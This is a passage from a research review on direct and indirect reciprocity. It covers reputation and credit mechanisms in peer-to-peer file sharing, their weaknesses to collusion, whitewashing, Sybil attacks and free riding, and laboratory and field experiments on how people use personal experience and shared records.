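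Their design uses these popular users as intermediaries. Suppose Ana has never dealt with Ben, but both have dealt with Dan. Dan gives Ben a signed statement of what Ben has contributed and received, which Ben shows to Ana. If Ben has given Dan twice as much as he got from him, and Dan has given Ana as much as he got from her, she scores Ben at 2 × 1 = 2. With several intermediaries, she takes the average. Information passes through only one intermediary at a time, so nobody needs a global record. When Piatek and colleagues built up each user's history from their data, over 99% of users shared at least one intermediary with a randomly chosen partner, and the median number shared was 83.

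One-hop reputations also work partly like money. When Ben helps someone on Dan's recommendation, that person's standing with Dan passes to Ben. The 2,000 most popular users accounted for only 1.6% of all downloads, so helping these intermediaries directly would create too little standing for everyone else to trade with. Piatek and colleagues had the intermediaries count direct help to themselves at 100 times its actual amount.

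In a test with 100 computers downloading a 25-megabyte file, one-hop reputations cut the median download time from 972 to 766 seconds. The improvement came from using past records to find users with fast connections. This result doesn't show that people would share more, which the design was mainly meant to achieve.

Credit between friends needs even less shared information. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *P2P Trading in Online Social Networks*, proposed that each pair of friends keep a running balance and limit how much either can owe. Suppose Ben is friends with Ana and Carla, who don't know each other. Ana sends Ben the film, so he owes her one credit. Ben sends Carla the album, so she owes him one. When Carla sends Ana the novel, Ana cancels Ben's debt in return, and Ben cancels Carla's. All balances return to zero after three uploads, and nobody has taken an unwanted file.

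Liu and colleagues proved that this always works when everyone gives as much as they receive, chains of friends connect them all, and they settle their accounts together. They call it "networked tit-for-tat" because each person balances accounts with the network as a whole rather than with each partner. If some people temporarily take more than they give, the credit limits restrict trade to the smallest total amount of credit that can pass from the net takers to the net givers.

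They tested the idea in a simulation of 10,000 users with friendships taken from the social network MySpace. With simultaneous swaps, about 90% of users got less than a quarter of the files they requested, although they could swap with anyone and each shared at least 50 files. This is compatible with the 96% figure from Aperjis and colleagues, which counts people who can make at least one trade, however few of the files they want they can get. The simulated users also gave up on a request after an hour.

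When credit existed only between direct friends, 70% of users got less than a tenth of what they requested. Allowing one intermediary gave each user more than 60 times as many potential partners and brought the success rate close to that of a single currency for everyone. Higher credit limits made more trades possible, but they weaken the incentive to upload because people can download for longer before they have to repay.

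## What does sharing records add, and what cheating does it invite?

Intermediaries and credit between friends let people draw on the experience of a few others. A file-sharing system could give every user a record of every transaction. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated users with private records and users with shared ones, and tested how several kinds of cheating affected them.

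### The same strategy with private and shared records

In each round, every player asks for one service and receives a request for one. The client who gets a service gains 7 points, and the server who provides it loses 1 point. The average score per round is 6 if everyone helps and 0 if nobody does.

Players whose requests fail don't know who refused them. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, for example, someone who has a file can ignore a search for it. Feldman and colleagues rejected tit-for-tat because a player can't copy a defection without knowing who defected. They rejected image scoring because it also counts defections.

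Their own strategy, Reciprocative, counts only the services that players provide and consume. A player's generosity is the number of services provided divided by the number consumed. Ana helps Ben with a probability equal to his generosity divided by hers, or always if the result is above 1. If Ben has provided 6 services and consumed 12, his generosity is 0.5. If Ana's is 0.75, she helps him two thirds of the time. If Reciprocative players didn't divide by their own generosity, those who had all consumed more than they provided would start refusing one another. With a private record, Ana knows only what Ben has provided to her and consumed from her.

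At the start, a third of the players always helped, a third always refused and a third were Reciprocative. Players rated each strategy by its past scores, using their own results and those of the players they dealt with. After each round, each player had a 5% chance of reconsidering their strategy. Those who reconsidered were more likely to switch to the top-rated strategy the further ahead it was.

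With private records, a population of 60 reached an average score of 3.7, but a population of 120 reached only 0.5. Defectors disappeared from the smaller population, yet Reciprocative players still sometimes refused one another. If Ana asked Ben for help twice without serving him in between, he turned her away, even if she had been helping other people. In the larger population, any two players met too rarely to build a useful record.

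Private records worked in much larger populations when players chose whom to ask. Players sent half their requests to people who had helped them before and half to people they had helped, who could now repay them. This stopped working when turnover was high, because past partners had often left. Shared records brought scores close to the maximum at every population size, and kept working until turnover reached about 10% of players per round.

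This comparison changes only the information, not the strategy, so it shows the effect of sharing records more clearly than a contest between tit-for-tat and a reputation rule would. But it assumes all shared records are true.

### False praise

Defectors can raise one another's standing by reporting services that never took place. In the simulations, each colluder claimed to have received 100 services from every other colluder it met. When players added up these reports, cooperation failed at every population size, including those where private records worked.

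Feldman and colleagues solved this by having players trust reports only as far as the reporter had helped them, directly or through others. Their method treats each person's services to another as a pipe, with a capacity equal to the number of services. The maximum flow from Dan to Ana is the most that could pass through all the pipes leading from him to her. Dan's reputation with Ana is

min(flow from Dan to Ana / flow from Ana to Dan, 1).

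Suppose the record contains these services:

- Dan gave Ben 3, and Ben gave Ana 5.
- Dan gave Carla 4, and Carla gave Ana 2.
- Ana gave Ben 8, and Ben gave Dan 10.

The route from Dan to Ana through Ben can carry 3 and the route through Carla can carry 2, so the total flow is 5. The flow from Ana to Dan is 8, so Dan's reputation with Ana is 5/8. Eve and Finn then falsely claim that Dan gave each of them 100 services. Neither has ever helped anyone outside their own group, so nothing can flow from them to Ana, and Dan's reputation stays at 5/8.

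With this method, cooperation survived even when a third of the population colluded. Maximum flow is slow to calculate in a large network, so the simulated players used a shortcut that sometimes missed a flow. Cooperation therefore declined as the population grew, but it survived in larger populations than it did with private records.

Eve can get around the method by actually helping Ana. If she gives Ana 4 services and then lies about Dan, the flow from Dan rises to 9 and his reputation to 1. Feldman and colleagues call someone in Eve's position a mole. She does the work while the other colluders benefit, so she has a reason to quit unless they reward her. The colluders then have to sustain cooperation among themselves, and the effort may outweigh what they gain.

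People can also lie to damage someone else's reputation, for example by denying that they received a service. If two people disagree about a transaction, Ana believes whoever is closer to her in the network, and ignores the transaction if they are equally close. Liars can still harm someone further from Ana than they are, but the damage depends on how many services they have really provided and received.

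### Whitewashing and the price of new names

In another set of simulations, defectors took a new name after every transaction. When Reciprocative players always helped strangers, as tit-for-tat does at a first meeting, cooperation failed completely.

Always refusing strangers worked with shared records, because players could see that someone new to them had helped others. It failed with private records, because two players who refused each other at their first meeting never built a good record with each other. Even with shared records, it failed unless some players helped everyone at the start.

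The best policy overall was to treat strangers according to how recent strangers had behaved. If recent strangers provided 4 services and consumed 6, Ana helps the next one with probability 4/6. With shared records, this policy did as well as always refusing strangers, up to a turnover of about 10% of players per round. With private records, it did much better than always refusing, because it gave cooperation a chance to start.

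Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated how much welfare is lost when people can change their names for free. In their model, a large population plays the donation game in random pairs, with b = 2 and c = 1, and everyone can see the full history of every name. After each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players. With permanent names, players can punish anyone who defected in the previous period, and almost everyone cooperates. With free name changes, a defector can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer.

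To prevent this, newcomers have to "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects with probability q. All others in good standing cooperate with each other. Defecting and returning under a new name saves a player 1. It then costs 2q(1 − α) in dues to established players, plus qα in dues that the player could have collected from newcomers. There is a 1 − α chance that the player is still around to bear this cost, so changing names doesn't pay if

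q(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1.

A share 2α(1 − α) of pairs consists of a newcomer and an established player, and each defection lowers a pair's total payoff by 1, or half a point per player. At the lowest q that works, average welfare is therefore

1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 if names are permanent. If 10% of players leave per period, established players have to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time, and welfare is 0.95. At 20%, it is 0.89, for a price of anarchy of about 1.13.

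Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes. Without mistakes, players could welcome newcomers as long as nobody had defected in the previous period. In a large population, though, someone makes a mistake in almost every period, so players would nearly always distrust newcomers.

The adaptive policy in the simulations, under which players help strangers for as long as strangers behave well, does not necessarily avoid this drawback. If nearly all newcomers are honest and everyone welcomes them, a single whitewasher can exploit that welcome without noticeably changing how people treat strangers. The policy did well against the few strategies chosen for the simulations, but a player might still gain by departing from it.

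An entry fee could replace the dues without wasting anything, because the money only changes hands, but a fee high enough to stop rich players from changing names may keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community. An intermediary can certify the pseudonym without seeing it by using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. Such pseudonyms would restore almost full cooperation while protecting people's privacy, but the intermediary would need a way to check who people are.

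### Exploiting a good record

People can also earn a good reputation and then exploit it. Feldman and colleagues ran simulations of 2,000 rounds in which players remembered everything and kept their names when they changed strategy. Cooperation thrived for about 600 rounds, until one cooperator began refusing all requests. Others kept helping this player because of its good record, so its score rose. More players copied it, and cooperation collapsed. When players discarded old records or gave them less weight, they soon noticed such changes, and cooperation remained high.

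Under the Reciprocative formula, a longer memory lets someone consume more before their generosity falls. Someone who has provided 1,000 services and consumed 1,000 can consume another 1,000 before their generosity falls to 0.5. If others remember only the last 20 transactions, half of them services provided, that person can consume only about seven more before it falls that far. Tit-for-tat players remember only the last move, so a traitor can cheat each of them just once before they retaliate. But a short memory also makes each honest error count for more.

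### Fake identities

Maximum flow limits how much Eve can gain for each accomplice, but she can add accomplices through a Sybil attack, which means creating fake identities to manipulate a system. Suppose she gives Ana 4 real services, creates 20 fake users and reports that each of them gave Eve 4 services. Ana's software calculates the flow from each fake user separately and gets 4 every time. If each fake user takes 4 services from Ana, Eve receives 80 in return for 4.

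Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, proved that many reputation systems have this weakness. In their model, people report the work they have done and received, and a central service uses the reports to score everyone asking for help. Helpers choose the person with the highest score. Seuken and Parkes looked for systems in which nobody could gain by lying about their own work. One way to do this is to ignore reports from anyone currently competing for help.

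They also wanted trust to carry over from one person to another. Under what they call strong transitive trust, once Eve has done enough work for Ana, everyone who has done enough work for Eve can get help from Ana, however many of them there are. This encourages people to help Eve even if they have never met Ana. But it also lets Eve obtain an unlimited amount of work in return for a fixed amount. Reports about fake helpers look exactly like reports about real ones, so a system that ignores people's names has to reward both. (The proof also assumes that people with no transactions don't affect anyone's score.)

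Some protection is possible under the weaker requirement that Eve's word be enough for at least one other person. Seuken and Parkes designed a system in which Ana's trust in Eve falls each time Ana helps someone because of Eve's reports. This limits how much Eve can gain from fake identities, but she can still gain something in every system that meets the weaker requirement and gives people no reason to lie.

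A system can remove even this gain by lowering Eve's own score whenever someone gets help because of her report. But then she may do better by not reporting people who really helped her. In Ali and Miller's model, too, victims of cheating stayed silent when telling the truth would leave them worse off.

Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found a mistake in a 2011 version of the impossibility result. It had ignored the real work that Eve must first do for Ana to carry out the attack. They showed that unlimited gains are still possible if adding more fake users never lowers the reputation of those already there, as with maximum flow.

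A system can limit the gains by capping the combined reputation of everyone Eve recommends at what one person would have received, with similar limits on longer chains of recommendations. But ten honest people who have helped Eve must then share the reputation that any one of them could have earned alone. Bounding the scores does not by itself limit the gains. Stannat and colleagues point to a version of PageRank, an algorithm that ranks people by their links, in which scores never exceed 1 but an attacker can still obtain unlimited work.

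Landa, Griffin and colleagues (2009) proposed another solution in *A Sybilproof Indirect Reciprocity Mechanism for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, which is to treat past help as credit that people use up. Suppose Ben owes Ana 5 services, Carla owes Ben 3, and Ana wants help from Carla. The three can transfer up to 3 units of credit. If they transfer all 3, Ben owes Ana 2, Carla owes Ben nothing, and Carla owes Ana 3, which Ana can claim directly. Creating twenty fake users would not give someone more credit to spend. As with the credit between friends that Liu and colleagues proposed, nobody can vouch for a fake user without using up their own credit on what that user takes.

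The design also discourages slander and whitewashing. Each user keeps the record of what it owes its neighbours and signs statements of these debts that the neighbours can check. If Ben understates his debt to Ana, she can reduce what she owes him by the same amount. A whitewasher returns with no credit, like an honest newcomer, and gets help only when others have capacity to spare.

In simulations by Landa and colleagues, users who could transfer credit received priority service for a much larger share of their requests than users limited to strict tit-for-tat. But each transfer destroys more credit than it creates; in the example, it removes 6 units and adds 3. Transfers eventually become impossible unless users help without using up existing credit or agree to extend new credit around a circle.

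### Free riding in BitTorrent

Users who rely only on their own experience don't have to worry about false reports, but free riders have still done well in BitTorrent. BitTorrent's inventor, Bram Cohen, described its exchange rule as tit-for-tat in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (2003), but Levin, LaCurts and colleagues argue in *BitTorrent is an Auction* that the rule works differently.

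In BitTorrent, each user's software divides its upload capacity equally among the few users who have recently sent it the most, plus at least one chosen at random. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate every time, but the best response to BitTorrent's rule is to send just enough to stay among the top few. Because the shares are equal, a user with plenty of capacity can also gain by uploading under several identities.

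Jun and Ahamad (2005), in *Incentives in BitTorrent Induce Free Riding*, tested the rule on 150 computers downloading a 33-megabyte file. Half were free riders that limited their uploads to 4 kilobytes per second. The free riders uploaded an average of 3 megabytes each, compared with 64 for the others, but finished just as quickly.

The two researchers then tried a rule closer to tit-for-tat. Users kept sending to a partner only while they had given at most one piece of the file more than they had received. The table gives the average download times:

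| | Free riders | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| BitTorrent's rule | 1,072 seconds | 1,075 seconds |
| Stricter rule | 6,068 seconds | 1,516 seconds |

Punishing free riders slowed downloads for everyone else. In tests without a separate group of free riders, downloads took an average of 1,123 seconds under BitTorrent's rule and 1,672 under the stricter one. Jun and Ahamad consider the delay worthwhile because they expect users would otherwise learn to free ride, but they did not test this. According to Levin and colleagues, Cohen also found the drawbacks of strict tit-for-tat too great and deliberately weakened it.

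Before designing one-hop reputations, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues measured how much BitTorrent users were giving away (*Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*). They observed about 300,000 internet addresses over two days in April 2006. According to their model, users who sent a partner about 14 kilobytes per second could be almost certain of getting something back, so they were giving away anything they sent above that rate.

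They then wrote BitTyrant, a program that looks for the partners who give the most in return for the least. On real downloads, it improved performance by a median of 70% for a user with an upload capacity of one megabit per second. But if everyone used such programs, average performance could fall, because many users depend on what fast users give away.

A program called BitThief exploits the random gifts instead. It connects to as many users as possible and downloads without uploading anything. Levin and colleagues point out that any one user can gain by doing this, but that downloads would slow for everyone if many did.

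Some of these problems can be fixed without sharing records. Levin and colleagues suggest giving each partner a share of capacity proportional to what that partner sent. Sending more then always brings more in return, and splitting into several identities doesn't increase the total. Newcomers have nothing to send, so they need separate help to get started.

Jun and Ahamad's stricter rule would still be open to whitewashing, which they did not test. A user with 40 partners can take one free piece from each, and the test file had about 260 pieces. A free rider with seven identities could therefore get the whole file without uploading anything, if the partners had the right pieces.

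### Which attacks each mechanism resists

Tit-for-tat is fully immune only to lies about third parties. The table compares it with a reputation system that has no special protection, and gives the cost of protecting the reputation system:

| Attack | Tit-for-tat | Unprotected shared records | Cost of protecting shared records |
|---|---|---|---|
| False praise and slander | Immune | Cooperation can collapse | Heavy computation, and less trust in people with few connections |
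| Whitewashing | One free favour from each partner per name | Lasting free riding if people welcome newcomers | Worse treatment of newcomers, entry fees or identity checks |
| Fake identities | One free favour from each partner per identity | Unlimited gains | Less reward for honest people who helped the same person |
| Exploiting a good record | One free favour from each partner | A long run of free favours | A short memory, which gives errors more weight |

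Tit-for-tat players ignore all reports, so false ones can't mislead them. But without true reports, they can't cooperate reliably with people they rarely meet.

Permanent identities would help both mechanisms, but especially reputation. They would prevent whitewashing and fake identities. The main remaining problems would be lies by real people, which maximum flow can limit, and the exploitation of good records, which a shorter memory can limit. Where anyone can create new names for free, a reputation system has to make newcomers earn trust and limit the influence of any one person's recommendation. Both restrictions reduce its main advantage over tit-for-tat, which is letting strangers help one another.

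## What do people do under each in experiments?

File-sharing software can copy a partner's last move or follow a rating exactly, but people may forgive more than a rule allows, distrust an accurate record or not bother to report a cheat. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, compared fixed partners with strangers who could see each other's records, using the same payoffs for both.

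### Strangers, strangers with records and fixed partners

In each round of the experiment, a buyer and a seller start with 35 cents each. The buyer can send the 35 cents to the seller for an item worth 50. The seller then chooses whether to ship the item, which costs 20. If the seller ships, both end up with 50 cents. If not, the seller has 70 and the buyer has nothing.

Students at Pennsylvania State University played 30 rounds, half of them as buyers and half as sellers. There were 48 people in each of three markets:

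- In the strangers market, nobody bought from the same seller twice, and buyers knew nothing about a seller's past.
- In the feedback market, nobody bought from the same seller twice either, but buyers saw a list of the seller's earlier shipping decisions.
- In the partners market, the same two people traded with each other in every round, and buyers saw the same kind of list.

A seller gains 20 cents by keeping the money and may lose 15 on each later sale. In theory, this threat works equally well in the feedback and partners markets, because a seller has as many sales left in both and the next buyer has the same information. (Purely selfish players who know when the game will end should never trade. But if buyers believe that a few sellers are honest by nature, the other sellers have a reason to imitate them until near the end.)

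The results did not fit this prediction. The table gives the share of buyers who placed an order:

| | Strangers | Feedback | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 37% | 56% | 83% |
| Seller had never received an order | 65% | 77% | 93% |
| Seller shipped the last order | not visible | 65% | 97% |
| Seller kept the money last time | not visible | 33% | 36% |

In the strangers market, sellers shipped about 36% of orders. Completed trades were 2.8 times as common with feedback as among strangers, and 1.8 times as common with fixed partners as with feedback. By these figures, about 13% of possible trades were completed among strangers, 37% with feedback and 67% with fixed partners, and average earnings were roughly 37, 41 and 45 cents per round, out of a possible 50. The gain over the strangers market was a little under half as large with feedback as with fixed partners.

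Trade among strangers declined throughout the experiment. In the other two markets it held fairly steady until the last two rounds and then collapsed, which suggests that most of the honest sellers were protecting future sales. Each market had only three independent sessions, so the evidence is less firm than one might expect from the number of participants. Still, all the differences between markets were statistically significant except the difference in buying between the strangers and feedback markets (p = 0.08).

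Fixed partners and strangers with records punished cheating about equally. After a seller kept the money, 36% of partners and 33% of strangers bought again. The gap between the two groups came instead from how buyers treated honest sellers and sellers with no record.

Bolton and colleagues attribute this to the benefits that a purchase gives other buyers. In the feedback market, a buyer who tried an unknown seller earned 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents earned by not buying. Later buyers learned from the purchase without sharing the risk. In the partners market, trying an unknown seller earned 40 cents on average, and the buyer kept the benefit of what they learned.

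Honest sellers in the feedback market also helped their competitors, because buyers whose last order had arrived were more willing to trust the next seller. These buyers bought from a seller with a good latest record 67% of the time, compared with 58% for buyers whom a different seller had just cheated. With fixed partners, the next seller was the same person, so the benefit of shipping stayed with the seller who shipped. Bolton and colleagues suggest that sites could reduce the spillover between sellers by showing buyers how often sellers in the whole market deliver.

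Both markets offered the same information and the same number of future sales, so neither factor can explain the gap. But partners also took turns as buyer and seller, so someone who kept a partner's money risked losing future orders and having the partner keep their money in return. In the feedback market, sellers did not see how a buyer had behaved as a seller, so a cheat risked only the loss of orders. The experiment can't separate the effect of retaliation by sellers from that of benefits that spill over to other people.

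Outside the laboratory, people with a fixed partner usually also have better information about that partner and can expect to interact for longer. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by Resnick and Zeckhauser in which 89% of eBay encounters over five months were one-time.

### When people have both kinds of information

The buyers in the feedback market had no personal history with the sellers they met. In *Personal experience and reputation interact in human decisions to help reciprocally*, Molleman, van den Broek and Egas (2013) let 180 students in the Netherlands use both personal experience and reputation. Groups of 12 played a donation game in random pairs for at least 100 periods. Helping cost 150 points and gave the recipient 250, with 300 points worth one euro.

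Players couldn't recognize one another. For 5 points, a donor could learn how often the recipient had recently helped that donor, and for another 5 points, how often the recipient had helped others. In the main version, each report covered up to six decisions. Any two players met about nine times in 100 periods on average, so they had some chance to build a relationship.

Helping was common in every session, though it declined towards the end. Donors checked a recipient's past before about half their decisions. They were more likely to help recipients who had helped them, and also more likely to help those who had helped others.

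When a recipient's reputation conflicted with the donor's own experience of them, donors followed their own experience in 70 of 112 cases. They helped 69% of recipients who had mostly helped them but not others, and 45% of those who had mostly helped others but not them. Each kind of information mattered less when the other was good, so people could still get help from someone they had refused if their reputation was good, or despite a bad reputation if they had treated that person well.

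Greater accuracy can't explain the preference for personal experience, because both reports in the main version were true. Personal experience was also usually older, because any two players rarely met. In a second version, the computer reversed one of the six decisions in each report of decisions towards others. Donors didn't help significantly less, but they bought relatively more reports about their own experience. In a third version, the report about others covered 20 decisions and the report about the donor's own experience covered only two, but many donors still paid for the shorter report.

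Relying on personal experience may be sensible. If Ben treats people according to how they have treated him, Ana can predict his next move towards her better from how he has treated her than from how he has treated Carla. The experiment does not show whether participants reasoned this way or resented a refusal more when they were the victim.

Melamed, Simpson and Abernathy (2020), in *The robustness of reciprocity*, tested whether each form of reciprocity survives when other forms are present. They recruited 709 people on the online platform Mechanical Turk, who each made six decisions about how many of 10 points to give to someone, who would receive double the amount. Before deciding, participants might learn how much the recipient had given them or given others, or how much somebody else had given them. They might also learn that the recipient or an onlooker could reward them afterwards.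 The researchers tested all 81 combinations of these conditions.

People gave about 0.5 points more if the recipient could repay them, and 0.4 more if one onlooker could reward them. A second onlooker added only another 0.1. They gave 0.18 more for each point the recipient had given to others, so a recipient who had given away all 10 points received 1.8 more than one who had given nothing. People also passed help on, giving 0.13 more for each point they had received from somebody else.

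Nearly all these effects persisted in every combination. The exception was that a recipient's generosity towards others made no difference once the recipient had already decided whether to give to the participant. Molleman's donors likewise put personal experience first. The prospect of a reward from an onlooker still increased giving in this situation, but by less than when direct reciprocity was absent.

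Participants gave less to someone who had given them four points or fewer than they gave when they had no information about direct repayment. They gave more only if the person had given them five points or more.

Melamed and colleagues simulated the other players by drawing their gifts at random, and paid every participant $2. This let them isolate each influence, but their results show only how people respond to a history, not whether a group can keep cooperating. The experiment also didn't measure welfare, so it can't rank the mechanisms by welfare.

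*How Altruistic Is Indirect Reciprocity?* (2020) examines why people respond to how someone treats others. In an experiment with an employer and two workers, workers responded to a co-worker's wage only when they couldn't see their own. They apparently used the co-worker's wage to guess how the employer would treat them, largely as a substitute for personal experience rather than out of concern for the co-worker.

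### Repaying the giver or rewarding someone else

Some researchers use the term indirect reciprocity for behaviour that doesn't involve a reputation. In *Direct versus Indirect Reciprocity*, Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues (2001) adapted a trust game in which one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to give back. They compared direct repayment with a version in which recipients rewarded someone else. They also varied whether everyone knew the multiplier or only donors did, to see whether donors with the higher multiplier would pretend to have the lower one.

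Later accounts of the result disagree. Ye, Hann and Viswanathan (2011), in *Truck, Barter, and Exchange*, report that donations were slightly but not significantly smaller under indirect reciprocity. Molleman and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of indirect reciprocity producing more help. If the difference was not significant, it doesn't favour either form.

Similar experiments have also produced conflicting results. According to Ye and colleagues, Güth et al. (2001) found much smaller donations under indirect reciprocity, while Stanca found that it had a stronger effect than direct reciprocity. Part of the problem is that researchers use "indirect reciprocity" to mean two different things. In *Measuring Indirect Reciprocity*, Stanca (2007) distinguishes passing help on from rewarding someone who has helped others. Only rewarding a helper resembles a reputation mechanism.

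Stanca's design also removed any strategic reason to reciprocate, so it is useful for measuring what people are inclined to do, but less useful for predicting which mechanism deters cheating when people expect to benefit from a good record. Recent research on passing help on also focuses on people's inclinations. In *Pay It Forward*, Chuan and Zhang (2025) found that altruism and gratitude-like reciprocity led people to give to strangers after an unrelated person had given to them, while a dislike of unequal outcomes reduced their giving.

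### Who bothers to report?

In the market experiment, the computer recorded every shipping decision accurately, without any effort from buyers. But buyers on real sites have little to gain from reviewing a seller after the deal is done. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that eBay users left feedback about half the time, so Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment overestimates the benefits of voluntary feedback.

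*Experimental investigations on information transmission and cooperation* (Nesterov, 2023) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with randomly changing partners. Nesterov ran the experiments with Kenju Kamei at the University of York in 2018. After a round, players could report what their partner had done or stay silent, but they couldn't lie. Reporting was either free or costly, and a report went either to the partner's next partner only or into a record visible to all later partners.

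| | Next partner sees the report | All later partners see it |
|---|---|---|
| Free reports | Most people report, and cooperation succeeds | Most people report, and cooperation succeeds |
| Costly reports | Few people report, and groups fail to establish strong cooperation | Few people report, but cooperation can develop as the record grows |

Even a few reports can support cooperation if the system keeps them permanently, because each one makes the record more informative. A report that only one person sees must deter cheating almost by itself. Tit-for-tat doesn't need reports, since victims already know what happened to them.

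In 2021, Nesterov ran further experiments at Durham University in which people could pay to rate a partner or write a review. People cooperated more with either option than with neither, and significantly more with reviews than with ratings alone. Their rating habits in the laboratory resembled those Nesterov found in Amazon sales of collectible Pokémon cards. None of these experiments included fixed partners, so they show which kinds of record work better but not whether any works as well as tit-for-tat.

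Direct reciprocity can also damage reputation records on sites where traders can review each other. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels found that traders answer negative reviews with negative reviews in retaliation. Other traders expect this and hold back their complaints, which makes the records too favourable and the market less efficient. So a victim who could safely punish a cheat by refusing to deal with them again may be unwilling to warn anyone else.

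### Separating reputation from the choice of partners

In all these laboratory experiments, the researchers assigned partners. In many real settings, people can leave a partner who cheats and find another. Leaving requires only personal experience, but choosing a good replacement is much easier with a record of past behavior. An experiment that introduces records and partner choice together can't show which one increases cooperation.

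Yim (2023), in *The effect of networks on cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, recruited 216 students at Iowa State University. In the first version, 29 fixed pairs played 20 rounds. In the second, 23 fixed pairs could also exchange messages from the sixth round. In the third, eight groups of 14 played with randomly changing partners for five rounds. After that, they could see everyone's reputation scores and past actions, and played with anyone who agreed to be their partner.

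Average cooperation was highest in the networks, where it increased significantly after the fifth round, when players began choosing partners. It declined over time in the fixed pairs without messages. Messages appeared to increase cooperation, but the effect was not significant. Cooperators tended to link to other cooperators, and defectors to other defectors.

Yim's network players had public records, could exclude defectors and could have several partners at once, while a fixed pair had none of these. The result shows that this combination works well, not that people respond better to reputation than to their own experience. It therefore need not contradict the result from the student markets, where fixed partners did best.

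A 2015 experiment by Edoardo Gallo and Chang Yan came closer to isolating the effect of records. Its four treatments varied how much participants knew about other people's past actions and about who was linked to whom. According to the University of Cambridge, cooperation was almost twice as high when people could see everyone's previous actions as when they could see only those of their immediate connections. Because the less informed groups could still see their connections' actions, the comparison measures the effect of a wider record rather than the effect of having any record.

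The Keynes Fund at Cambridge reports that showing people the whole network in addition to everyone's record had no effect on total cooperation but changed who cooperated with whom. Cooperators formed a separate community, where they cooperated more and earned more from their interactions than members of the less cooperative community. Gallo notes that whether such separation is desirable depends on the behaviour that leads to it.

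Researchers dispute whether people can sustain cooperation by changing partners without any reputation. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson reported a large experiment in which cooperation arose in changing networks even in a treatment labelled "no reputation". Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018) reply in *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* that players in this treatment could see others' last actions when they chose what to do and whom to link to. They argue that this information is itself a reputation.

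The disagreement is partly about definitions. Tit-for-tat uses only what a partner last did to the player. A player who also sees what potential partners last did to others has a short first-order record. If participants had that record, the experiment can't show that partner choice works without reputation.

Not all network experiments find that reputation helps. Cuesta and colleagues cite a 2016 test by Corten and co-authors whose title states that reputation effects in social networks "do not promote cooperation".

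Reputation records also support less cooperation when they are unreliable. In *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks*, Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2022) varied how certain people were of others' reputations and how quickly the network changed. Uncertainty significantly reduced cooperation, while the speed of change had only a secondary effect. People were more willing to form or keep a link with someone when they were unsure of that person's record, which made it harder for cooperators to cluster. This leniency was significant only in fast-changing networks.

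When records were unreliable, participants gave others the benefit of the doubt, although being harsher is often the better strategy in the models discussed earlier. Their leniency spared some innocent people but also made it easier to get away with defecting.

### How people read a record

When people see a list of someone's past actions, they seem to use all of it, with extra weight on the latest one. Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015), in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, found that a weighted average describes their judgements well:

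reputation = w × last action + (1 − w) × share of all past actions that were cooperative,

where the last action counts as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. *Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) gives a typical value for w of 0.165, based on the same experiments. Tit-for-tat corresponds to w = 1.

With w = 0.165, someone who has cooperated 20 times in a row has a reputation of 1. One defection lowers it to about 0.80, and five in a row lower it to about 0.67. A person who judges others this way notices a change in behaviour sooner than a simple average would show it, but still gives a former cooperator considerable credit. The same weakness destroyed cooperation in the file-sharing simulations with unlimited memory.

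Buyers in the market experiment reacted more strongly. Purchases fell from 65% to 33% when a single unfilled order was the latest entry. Buyers gave more weight to recent decisions than to old ones, and a recent failure to ship affected them more reliably than a recent success. Bolton and colleagues conclude that sites shouldn't show only a running total, because it hides the information buyers care about most and gives established sellers a growing incentive to cheat.

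### People use both mechanisms to swap books

Field data show that people can use both direct and indirect reciprocity. Ye and colleagues analyzed more than 1.5 million transactions from January 2009 to March 2011 among over 50,000 users of a website where people give books to one another. Users earn a point for giving a book and spend one to request a book. The site also displays ratings and each user's history of giving and receiving.

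Although the points make direct swaps unnecessary, about 40% of users exchanged books in both directions with some partners and in only one direction with others. Among 4,048 active traders, books exchanged with two-way partners were scarcer, with 1.14 requests per available copy compared with 0.82 for books exchanged with other partners. They also arrived slightly sooner, after an average of 6.8 days instead of 7.0.

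Both forms of reciprocity made transactions more likely to succeed, but only direct reciprocity was associated with faster delivery. This may be because givers earn the same point whether they mail a book today or next week, while a giver who hopes to get a scarce book from the recipient has a reason to please them.

These are observations of ordinary trading, not an experiment. People with similar tastes are more likely to become two-way partners, and such pairs may also differ from others in other ways. Still, the results suggest that a shared system can bring strangers together without replacing the relationships that develop between them. Bolton and colleagues describe something similar in Vietnam after the market reforms of the 1980s, when entrepreneurs met in teahouses and bars to discuss which customers were reliable. In one sample, about half of the entrepreneurs had no earlier connection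 to the businesses that became their long-standing partners.

### Do people use higher-order records?

The experiments that compare personal experience with reputation didn't provide a higher-order record, so they offer little evidence about whether people would use one. Molleman's donors saw how often a recipient had helped others, but not whether those others had deserved help. Melamed's participants learned how much the recipient had given to a third party, but nothing about the third party's own behaviour.

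In the feedback market, buyers could refuse to deal with a cheat without hurting their own reputation, even with a first-order record, because the record listed only what people did as sellers. Molleman's donors couldn't, because every refusal counted against them. Many trading sites work like the feedback market, since nobody rates a customer for shopping elsewhere. When people punish in one role and earn their reputation in another, they don't need a higher-order record to justify a refusal.

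People can take the recipient's standing into account when researchers describe it. Participants did so in the scenarios that Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki used, but those participants were only judging imaginary people.

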